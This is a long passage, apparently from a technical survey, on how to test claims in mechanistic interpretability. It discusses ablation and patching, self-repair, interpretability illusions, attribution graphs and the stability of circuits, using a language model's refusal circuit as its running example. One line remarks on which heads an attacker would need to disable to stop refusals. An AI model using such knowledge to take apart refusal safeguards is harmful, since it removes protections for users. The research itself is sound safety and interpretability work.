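The last row shows why the later writes have to be held fixed. Laptev and colleagues mention evidence that language models can repair themselves after an intervention. In an ordinary ablation, such a repair would make a carried feature look like a recomputed one. Fixing the writes prevents the repair, so the later copy of a carried feature disappears as it should.

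But the fixed-write ablation also removes the later copy when layer 12 cancels the feature and layer 13 recomputes it. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by looking at the individual terms $r \cdot w_k$ in the original run. The terms are all close to zero if the stream simply carries the feature, whereas one is about −5 and another about +5 if one layer cancels the feature and another writes it again. To claim that the stream carries a feature, researchers therefore need to show that the later copy disappears when the writes are fixed and that no layer in between erases the original.

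In the run with free writes, the researchers should remove the feature at every token where it appears. Otherwise, an attention head at layer 15 could copy it from the word "bomb" to the end of the prompt, and the researchers could mistake the copy for recomputation. They should also keep the dictionary's reconstruction error in place and, as a control, remove an unrelated direction of the same size.

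A later copy that survives both ablations is only provisional evidence of recomputation, because the latent may have captured just part of the feature at layer 10. Cho and colleagues ablated latents for single words and tested whether this changed how strongly later layers pointed to the same word. They found effects from 92 to 100% of the starting layers with two families of dictionaries for Gemma models, but from only 31 to 34% with a third family, trained on Llama models. The models differed as well as the dictionaries, but the two Gemma families also gave different results for the same words on the same models. Before concluding that later layers recompute the danger feature, the researchers should repeat the ablation with a second dictionary or remove the whole subspace that several related latents span.

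Real features will often fall between the cases in the table. In the second row, the fixed-write ablation lowers the strength from 8 to 3, so the stream carries five eighths of the feature and a later layer adds the rest in response. Reporting that share for each layer is more informative than saying only that the feature persists. For a rewritten feature, the share is zero even though the information survives, so a claim of persistence should state that the direction did not survive.

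## Claims that specific components compute a feature

Researchers who say that heads 3 and 7 of layer 9 compute the danger feature may mean any of four things:

1. **Carrying:** the heads' outputs contain the information that a request is harmful.
2. **Effect:** changing these outputs changes whether the model refuses.
3. **Writing:** the heads add the danger direction to the residual stream at a position where it was missing.
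4. **Role:** the heads do a particular job, such as checking whether a verb and its object are dangerous together, and do it on requests that the researchers have not tried.

The claims get stronger down the list, with one exception. A head can write a direction that no later component reads, so writing does not imply an effect. Showing that a head carries a feature is easy and means little by itself, because many later heads can pick up the danger direction once some layer has written it into the residual stream. A successful probe on head 3 is therefore interesting only if probes on comparable heads do worse.

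### Removing and swapping a head's output

To test for an effect, researchers can ablate the head, but they must choose what replaces its output. Zero is an arbitrary choice, because later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeroing gave noisy results and used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference texts. This removes only the information that varies among those texts. If the reference texts for heads 3 and 7 were all harmful requests, the average would still contain the danger signal, and the model would probably still refuse. Harmless requests with the same grammar would be better reference texts.

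Patching can be done in two directions. Copying a head's output from a harmful prompt into a harmless one tests whether that output is sufficient for a refusal, given everything else in the harmless prompt. Copying the head's output from the harmless prompt into the harmful one tests whether the original output was necessary. Suppose the model refuses if either head 3 or head 7 signals danger. Patching head 3 into the harmless prompt then causes a refusal, but patching it into the harmful prompt changes nothing, because head 7 still signals danger. If the model refuses only when both heads signal danger, patching head 3 into the harmless prompt changes nothing, but patching it into the harmful prompt prevents the refusal. A researcher who tested only one direction could therefore find head 3 decisive or irrelevant, depending on which one they chose.

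### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. On sentences of this type, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and it was higher 99.3% of the time.

They worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component. Path patching changes it only along chosen routes:

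1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the output of the head under test.
3. Run the original sentence again with the head's output from step 2, but hold all other heads at their original values.

Any change in the logits must then have reached them without passing through another head. Three heads in the last layers directly raised the logit of the correct name, and two others lowered it. To find out what influenced the first three, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with those heads as the receivers instead of the logits, and continued this way back to the start of the sentence.

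Wang and colleagues also tested what each group of heads did. The three helpful heads attended mostly to the right name and appeared to copy it, so the researchers called them Name Movers. When they passed a name's vector through one of these heads, the name was among the five most likely tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Four heads in the middle layers, the S-Inhibition heads, steered the Name Movers away from the repeated name, and several earlier heads detected the repetition.

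The earlier heads might have signaled either which name to avoid or that name's position. Wang and colleagues tested these possibilities separately by patching in outputs from sentences that differed only in the names or only in the position. Changing the position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves, while changing only the names had less than 8%. This is much better evidence of the earlier heads' role than an ablation, which would have removed both kinds of information together.

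### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven groups. To evaluate it, Wang and colleagues defined $F(C)$ as the average logit difference when they mean-ablated every head outside a circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ as the value for the whole model. They set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
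- **Completeness:** the two still agree after the same damage, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every head $v$ in the circuit matters under some condition, so there is a set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

A completeness test can show that a circuit is missing components even when the circuit is faithful. If a model has two parallel routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that route from both the circuit and the model, only the model still produces the answer.

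The 26 heads reached 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit also appeared complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and a search for the worst ones found some whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, almost as much as the model's original logit difference. A simpler circuit that lacked two of the seven groups came within 0.1 of the model's performance, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete circuit.

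The 87% also depends on the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left in place. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The result therefore concerns which heads matter when the MLPs are working.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names appear twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when an extra sentence repeated the right name, but only 0.4% of the time when the extra sentence mentioned the wrong name instead. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. Still, the prediction could have failed, and it concerned sentences outside the original set.

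### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Anyone who had started with this ablation would have concluded that the Name Movers barely matter.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that attention layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backups.

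Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much of the damage a model repairs. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without help from later components. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in this direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

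If an attention head adds 0.5 directly to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this kind of repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair requires no backup head at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so $S$ falls to some $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more:

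$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. For one head they examined closely, the ratio exceeded 1 on about 91% of the relevant tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

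A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unused. Researchers should also report the component's direct effect, and repeat the ablation with later components and the rescaling held at their original values. For latents, the result can also depend on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues found that deleting latents for single words significantly lowered the word's logit in 178 of the 208 layer conditions they tested. But with the dictionaries for Llama models, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98% of the time.

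Whether the backup heads belong in the circuit depends on the purpose. An explanation of how the model normally refuses can omit them, but a list of the heads an attacker would have to disable needs to include them.

### The patching illusion

Backups can make an important component look unimportant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching only one direction in a component's activation can cause the opposite error.

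Suppose the activation has two coordinates, $(a, b)$. Coordinate $a$ is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but no later component reads it. Later components do read $b$, and a positive value makes the model refuse, but $b$ is always zero on real prompts. This component plays no part in the model's refusals. Now patch along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a harmful prompt, with activation $s = (1,0)$, into a harmless one, with activation $t = (-1,0)$:

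$$t' = t + \big((s - t)\cdot v\big)\,v = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,1).$$

Coordinate $b$ is now 1, and the model refuses. The patch switched on $b$ through the difference in $a$, a route the model never used. Patching $a$ alone would have had no effect because the rest of the model doesn't use it. Patching $b$ alone, or the whole activation, would have left $b$ at zero.

MLPs have many dimensions that make this possible. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on the output. Wang and colleagues had found that an MLP between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used an optimizer to search that MLP for the direction that best switched the position signal when patched, and did the same in the residual stream. The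 table gives the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the optimizer found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, where the middle row covers only what the Name Movers read, the three results agree. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the part that nothing reads, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search can find an effective direction even in an MLP that has learned nothing.

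The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ in the example might instead both carry the danger signal and have opposite effects that normally cancel, in which case the patch would only have separated them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because such directions exist even with random weights, and signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare.

### The reply and the controls it suggests

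In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects given that name are real facts about how networks spread information over many neurons, and that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It maps an input $x$ to the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. Both sides accept the third coordinate as the faithful direction, and patching it from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. The component of this direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would classify the faithful direction as an illusion.

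The figure of 1.8 depends on using a vector shorter than length one, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a unit vector. With a unit vector, the output reaches 5 and the faithful direction passes. The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which Makelov and colleagues call illusory, also passes, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that this test cannot settle the matter in the toy network, although their calculation is not the best reason. Patching the whole component is more informative. It changes the output of the toy network, where the hidden layer clearly takes part in the computation, but it did not push GPT-2 toward the wrong name.

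Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the effect by logit difference. The MLP patch cut the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so three patches of this size would together change the answer. Both points are reasonable, and reporting both numbers shows readers how large the effect was and how often it changed the answer.

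Wu and colleagues' strongest objection is to the second experiment, on factual recall, in which the direction was optimized on a single pair of facts. A direction found this way may simply return the answer from the other prompt. They ask for training on many examples and testing on different ones, as Makelov and colleagues had done for the sentences with two names.

Wu and colleagues traced most of the position signal in GPT-2 to one attention layer. Patching along the best direction switched the answer in about 11% of cases before that layer and about 69% after it. No single head in the layer could switch the answer, and the layer's two S-Inhibition heads together switched it in less than 20% of cases. This measure misses contributions too small to change an answer, but the claim that these two heads write the position signal is evidently too simple.

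### A stress test for the roles of heads

A head can pass several of these tests and still lack the role that researchers give it, according to Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. Quirke searched three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that matter for simple tasks, such as arithmetic, comparing numbers or adding clock times. For each candidate there were four questions:

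- **Necessity:** does removing the head harm this task more than others?
- **Decodability:** can a probe read the task from the head's output?
- **Reversibility:** does restoring the original output repair the harm?
- **Transfer:** does moving the output into another prompt make the model do the computation from the first prompt?

In Alibaba's Qwen model, removing five attention heads cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5 on questions about clock times and by at most 1.6 on other tasks. The most important of the five heads contained readable information about the task, and restoring its output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. When Quirke moved this head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, the probability of the addition answer rose by a factor of about 3.4, but it rose by a factor of about 3.8 when the output came from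 another subtraction prompt. The head had therefore carried over something general about the prompt rather than the instruction to add, although the first result alone looked like a successful transfer.

Quirke ran the full transfer test, with its controls, on roughly 8 of the 15 model-task combinations. None of the heads tested transferred a computation cleanly.

The models may still have transferable state despite these failures. When the prompt left the task open, applying the method to a direction already known to represent a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small network trained for the purpose, the method could override an instruction in one of three training runs, and the other two runs had no compact state to move. The test is also hard for a single head to pass, because all the other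 heads in the subtraction prompt still push the output toward subtraction. The most important Qwen head is in the first layer, where it can only combine raw token vectors, so it was unlikely to contain a decision about which operation to perform.

Quirke's result mainly limits what researchers can conclude from the first three tests. Those tests support the claim that a head contributes to a task. If the head also selects the computation, transfer should occur, but in these cases it did not.

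### Latents that appear only after an MLP

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output, which seems to offer an easier way to support claims that an MLP writes a feature. They interpreted the post-only latents, which have a decoder vector for the output but none for the stream before the MLP, as newly computed by the MLP. One of these latents fires on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs are latents for the individual words.

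Calling uniqueness "newly computed" may be too strong. The crosscoder calculates the uniqueness latent from the residual stream before the MLP, using one weighted sum and a cutoff at zero, so a simple readout could detect uniqueness before the MLP acts. The latent may lack a decoder vector for the pre-MLP stream only because the latents for the individual words already reconstruct that stream, and another vector would increase the sparsity penalty. An earlier layer might also have represented uniqueness along another direction.

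To show that the MLP computes the feature, researchers would first have to compare the MLP with its best linear approximation. If the approximation writes the uniqueness direction just as accurately, the MLP has only moved existing information to a new direction. If the approximation does much worse, the MLP's nonlinear step helps compute the feature.

According to the crosscoder, an input latent $i$ contributes $z_i\,(e \cdot d_i)$ to the uniqueness latent, where $e$ is the uniqueness latent's encoder vector. The researchers can next test this on the real MLP by subtracting $z_i d_i$ from its input and checking whether its output along the uniqueness direction falls as the crosscoder predicts. They should also train a crosscoder around an MLP with random weights. If that crosscoder has just as many post-only latents, their presence isn't evidence of what the original MLP has learned.

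### Checking attribution graphs in the original model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build whole circuits out of latents. They use a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate the model's MLPs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP there and in every later layer:

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k,$$

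where $z_k$ holds the activations of the latents that read layer $k$.

Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model made of readable parts. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer, as "error nodes", and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, and the direct influence of one latent on another is the activation of the first times a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows the strongest of these influences.

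The exact match is not evidence for the graph, because the error nodes would make up for any shortfall. For example, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact in a model but kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the share of influence running from prompt to output entirely through latents fell by about 0.3. A more lenient score that credits partial explanations fell by only about 0.06, because the error nodes had absorbed much of what the transcoder could no longer describe.

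Even a transcoder that needed no corrections might compute its outputs differently from the part of the model it replaces. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that comparing outputs cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs, so an attribution graph remains a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the model.

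Ameisen and colleagues test their attribution graphs in the original model by changing a group of latents, typically to the negative of their original values, and comparing the effects with what the graph predicts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit of the sum and another computes its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still about the right size but had the wrong last digit, as the graph predicted.

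Ameisen and colleagues found that, across many pairs of latents, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation in the original model. When they made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The discrepancies grew quickly over further layers, so single links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

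The transcoder can also simplify the mechanism itself. When each layer had a separate transcoder, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other repeatedly. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the repeated Copenhagen latents to a few in the first layer. If the original model contains this back-and-forth activation, the graph leaves it out.

The frozen attention patterns are a more serious limitation for claims about heads. A graph could show that information passed from the word "bomb" to the end of the prompt, but not why heads 3 and 7 attended to "bomb". The interventions usually keep the attention patterns fixed too, so they would not reveal an incorrect explanation of why the heads attended to that word.

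A change as large as reversing a latent's sign could disturb the model no matter which latents researchers choose. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a suitable control, which uses random latents from outside the labeled groups and matches the number tested in each layer.

### The standard for each claim

For heads 3 and 7, the four claims call for the following evidence:

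| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying | A probe on the heads' outputs recognizes harmful requests among new prompts, including hard negatives | Probes do equally well on a model with random weights |
| Effect | Patching the heads' whole outputs changes refusals on new prompts, in at least one direction | Patching two other heads of the same layer has the same effect |
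| Writing | The danger readout is near zero before layer 9, and the heads' own outputs account for its rise | The readout was already high, or another component accounts for the rise |
| Role | The proposed job predicts what happens on new kinds of prompts and when only the relevant content changes | Controls without that content have the same effect |

If patching a component has no effect, the researchers should look for backup components that compensate for the patched one before they drop the claim. If patching does have an effect, they should state which other pathways to refusal they have assumed are not involved.

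Researchers can check whether heads write a feature to the residual stream by adding up their contributions, because the stream is a sum. If $r$ is the readout direction, each head contributes $r \cdot \Delta h$ at the final position, which can be compared with the total. To show that the heads compute the feature rather than copy it, researchers also need to show that danger cannot be read at the positions the heads attend to. For a given attention pattern, a head only sums linear transformations of the vectors at those positions. If it combines "build" and "bomb" into a representation of danger that was not already there, the nonlinearity must come from how the attention pattern is computed, and changing that pattern should change the representation.

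A claim about a component's role should state precisely what the component computes, because different computations predict different results. If two attention heads check whether a verb and its object are dangerous together, they should respond to "build a bomb" but not to "defuse a bomb" or "build a boat". If the heads determine whether the model refuses, copying their outputs from a harmful prompt into a harmless one should cause a refusal, while copying outputs from another harmless prompt should not. If this transfer fails but the other tests succeed, researchers can still report that the heads write the danger direction and affect refusals, but not that they determine whether the model refuses.

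## Whether a second analysis would find the same circuit

Suppose the claim about heads 3 and 7 passes all of these tests. Another team then studies refusals in the same chat model, using different prompts and a different kind of ablation, and reports a circuit of heads 2 and 11 in layer 10, which also passes the tests. This can happen without either team making a mistake, because an intervention test evaluates one circuit and doesn't show whether other circuits would also pass.

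In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. A circuit is non-identifiable if several circuits meet every criterion researchers have set, so that no amount of additional data of the same kind would distinguish them.

### Two circuits in four neurons

Suppose a network receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, a function known as XOR. It has four hidden neurons:

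$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

It outputs 1 if $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ is greater than 0.5.

One researcher deletes $h_3$ and $h_4$, finds that the network still gives the right answer on all four inputs, and concludes that it checks for "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$". A colleague deletes $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead, also gets four right answers, and concludes that the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. The two circuits share no neurons and use different algorithms. Deleting either pair alone changes none of the answers, so a necessity test would count equally against both circuits.

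Trained networks have the same ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 circuits reproduced the behavior perfectly, and each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and swapped activations between inputs to find groups of neurons that acted like the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so causal tests did not single out one explanation either.

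These counts overstate the ambiguity, because a circuit and the same circuit with one useless connection count as two, and a function with four possible inputs constrains a network very little. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations. But the number rose quickly with network size, from a median of 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow them to one.

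As with rival dictionaries, a rival circuit does not refute narrow claims, such as the claim that ablating heads 3 and 7 stops the model from refusing. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation can be good enough for prediction or control without being unique. But a rival circuit does contradict the claim that heads 3 and 7 are the only mechanism, or that a model without them could not refuse.

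### When any algorithm fits any network

Causal abstraction is a formal version of the search for an algorithm's variables inside a network. Researchers convert a layer's activations $h$ into new coordinates $\phi(h)$ and assign some to each variable of the algorithm. They swap a variable's coordinates between two inputs, convert back with $\phi^{-1}$, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. $\phi$ is usually a rotation, which builds in the assumption that features are directions.

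Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction any algorithm fits any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Each layer's activations preserve all the information in the input.
3. At each layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
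5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, if the activations preserve the whole input, $\phi$ can calculate the algorithm's variables by itself. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The match then depends on the computation inside $\phi$, so it isn't evidence about the network.

This also happens in practice. Sentences in the indirect object task can mention two people's names in the order ABAB or ABBA, and one simple algorithm for the task uses a single variable to record the order. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible nonlinear $\phi$ to align this algorithm almost perfectly with Pythia models that had random weights and could not do the task. A linear $\phi$ came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model. The method's results are therefore informative only because $\phi$ is restricted to linear maps,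 and they are only as trustworthy as the assumption that features are linear. Researchers who use a nonlinear map should show that the same kind of map fails on random weights.

### The ablation partly defines the task

Doubts about the stability of circuits began with the scores that researchers use to evaluate them. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit for identifying indirect objects reached 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated this score with small changes of method in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when they patched in outputs from another sentence instead of average outputs, and when they ablated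 at every token position.

Even the order of averaging and dividing mattered. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's average gives 100%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

Some of these differences arise because the analyses study slightly different tasks, so two teams that used different ablations may both be right. Zero ablation, unlike mean ablation, also deletes the information that a name comes next, so the circuit then has to include the components that make the model produce a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers also specify the ablation and the metric.

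### Resampling the prompts

Two teams can disagree even with identical methods if they use different samples of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from limited data. The importance of a connection $e$ is an average over prompts,

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\big[S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})\big],$$

where $S$ is the change in the output when $e$ carries its value from a corrupted prompt $x_{\text{corr}}$ and everything else comes from the prompt $x$. In GPT-2 small, the exact scores of a connection had a standard deviation of about half their mean. With a popular gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Any cutoff for inclusion in the circuit then turns small differences in the averages into different circuits.

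To measure the result, they redrew the prompts 100 times with replacement, repeated the search each time and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical sets of connections and 0 for sets with none in common. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this score share about 72% of their connections.

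Changes in the method had larger effects. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, two ways of scoring connections for the indirect object task gave circuits of six and nine connections, with only one in common. But both circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so neither was a good explanation. Another task, completing a date with a later year, gives better evidence because each circuit disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. Those circuits had 10 and 28 connections, with three in common.

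Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More prompts or better approximations can fix instability, but not non-identifiability, where several circuits are equally good.

The method of comparison can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared the ten most important attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Many heads had tied scores. When the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order in both models, the Jaccard index was 0.67. With random tie-breaking, it was 0.03. In another comparison, two searches of the same model agreed at about 0.8, but random selections of the same size from the same candidates reached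 0.75 to 0.77.

One claim in the study rests on stronger evidence than the overlap scores. The circuits for proofs that combine two rules contained components that were missing from the circuits for the separate rules. When Sheng and Fu removed these components from the model with 75% of its weights set to zero, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. This result supports a claim about what this set of components does, even if another search would have found a somewhat different set.

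### Formal tests against chance

Researchers can also test a single circuit statistically. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit does better than the full model on about half of the inputs and worse on the other half. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, then $|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac12| < \epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in their experiments.
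- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection of the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

Two circuits that programmers had built into tiny transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, the one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, the one for completing code documentation passed only minimality, and the ones for indirect objects and later years failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and half from the later-years circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

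Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random ones. For sufficiency, a circuit has to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, with 95% confidence. If researchers draw 100 random circuits, this means beating at least 96 of them. The indirect object circuit passed this test even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. For partial necessity, removing the circuit has to do more damage than removing a random one.

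A circuit passes the strict tests if the data do not show a departure from the ideal, so it is easier to pass with few prompts than with many. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often bad circuits pass the first two. None of the five tests rules out a rival circuit. In the four-neuron network, both circuits would pass the equivalence test if the score recorded only whether the answer was right and a tie counted as half a win.

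### 15,840 analyses of one task

The largest study of this problem comes from Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of their systems, and Mahale investigated whether two competent analysts would file the same account. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. Mahale combined the options for seven choices, taking each option from a published implementation:

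| Choice | Options | Pairs of statements that differ if all analysts use the same option |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective for discovering the circuit | 7 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed for selecting prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Two of the ablations use no corrupted prompts, so the grid had 18,480 combinations. One discovery objective crashed in the software, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

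A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers (early, middle or late) dominated it and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses gave statement $c$, the share of pairs that differ is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

It came to 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of analyses, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file only if a large majority of reasonable analyses support it. The most lenient standard in the study was 80%, far above 41.1%. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04.

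Before running the main analysis, Mahale preregistered the analysis plan, the thresholds and two alternative abstracts in a public repository. This is valuable in circuit research, where an author could otherwise choose from thousands of possible analyses and publish whichever looks best. Some of the chosen settings are doubtful, however, and preregistering them does not make them reasonable.

Many of the analyses produced circuits that hardly do the task. A third of the 7,561 circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of this size were right about 51% of the time, when guessing between the two names would give 50%. A careful analyst would have rejected them. Another 27% had 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller. Based on the published counts, about 47% of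 pairs differed in size by a factor of at least 25, which caps their index at 0.04. The median overlap of 4% is therefore mostly a result of the differences in size.

Size also affects the statements. Mahale reports that only 27.5% of pairs of equal-sized circuits gave different statements, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The counts imply that 87% of this remaining disagreement came from the ten-connection circuits. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections gave the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, so their agreement means little. The most convincing evidence of real disagreement comes from the circuits with 1,000 and 2,000 connections, where more than half of the pairs differed even though random circuits of the same sizes always gave the same statement.

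The statements are also crude, because they describe where most of a circuit lies and how big it is, but not what it computes. Mahale considers "early layers" and "late layers" contradictory. But in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, some heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the right one. Two analysts could agree on that account and still disagree about which part is larger.

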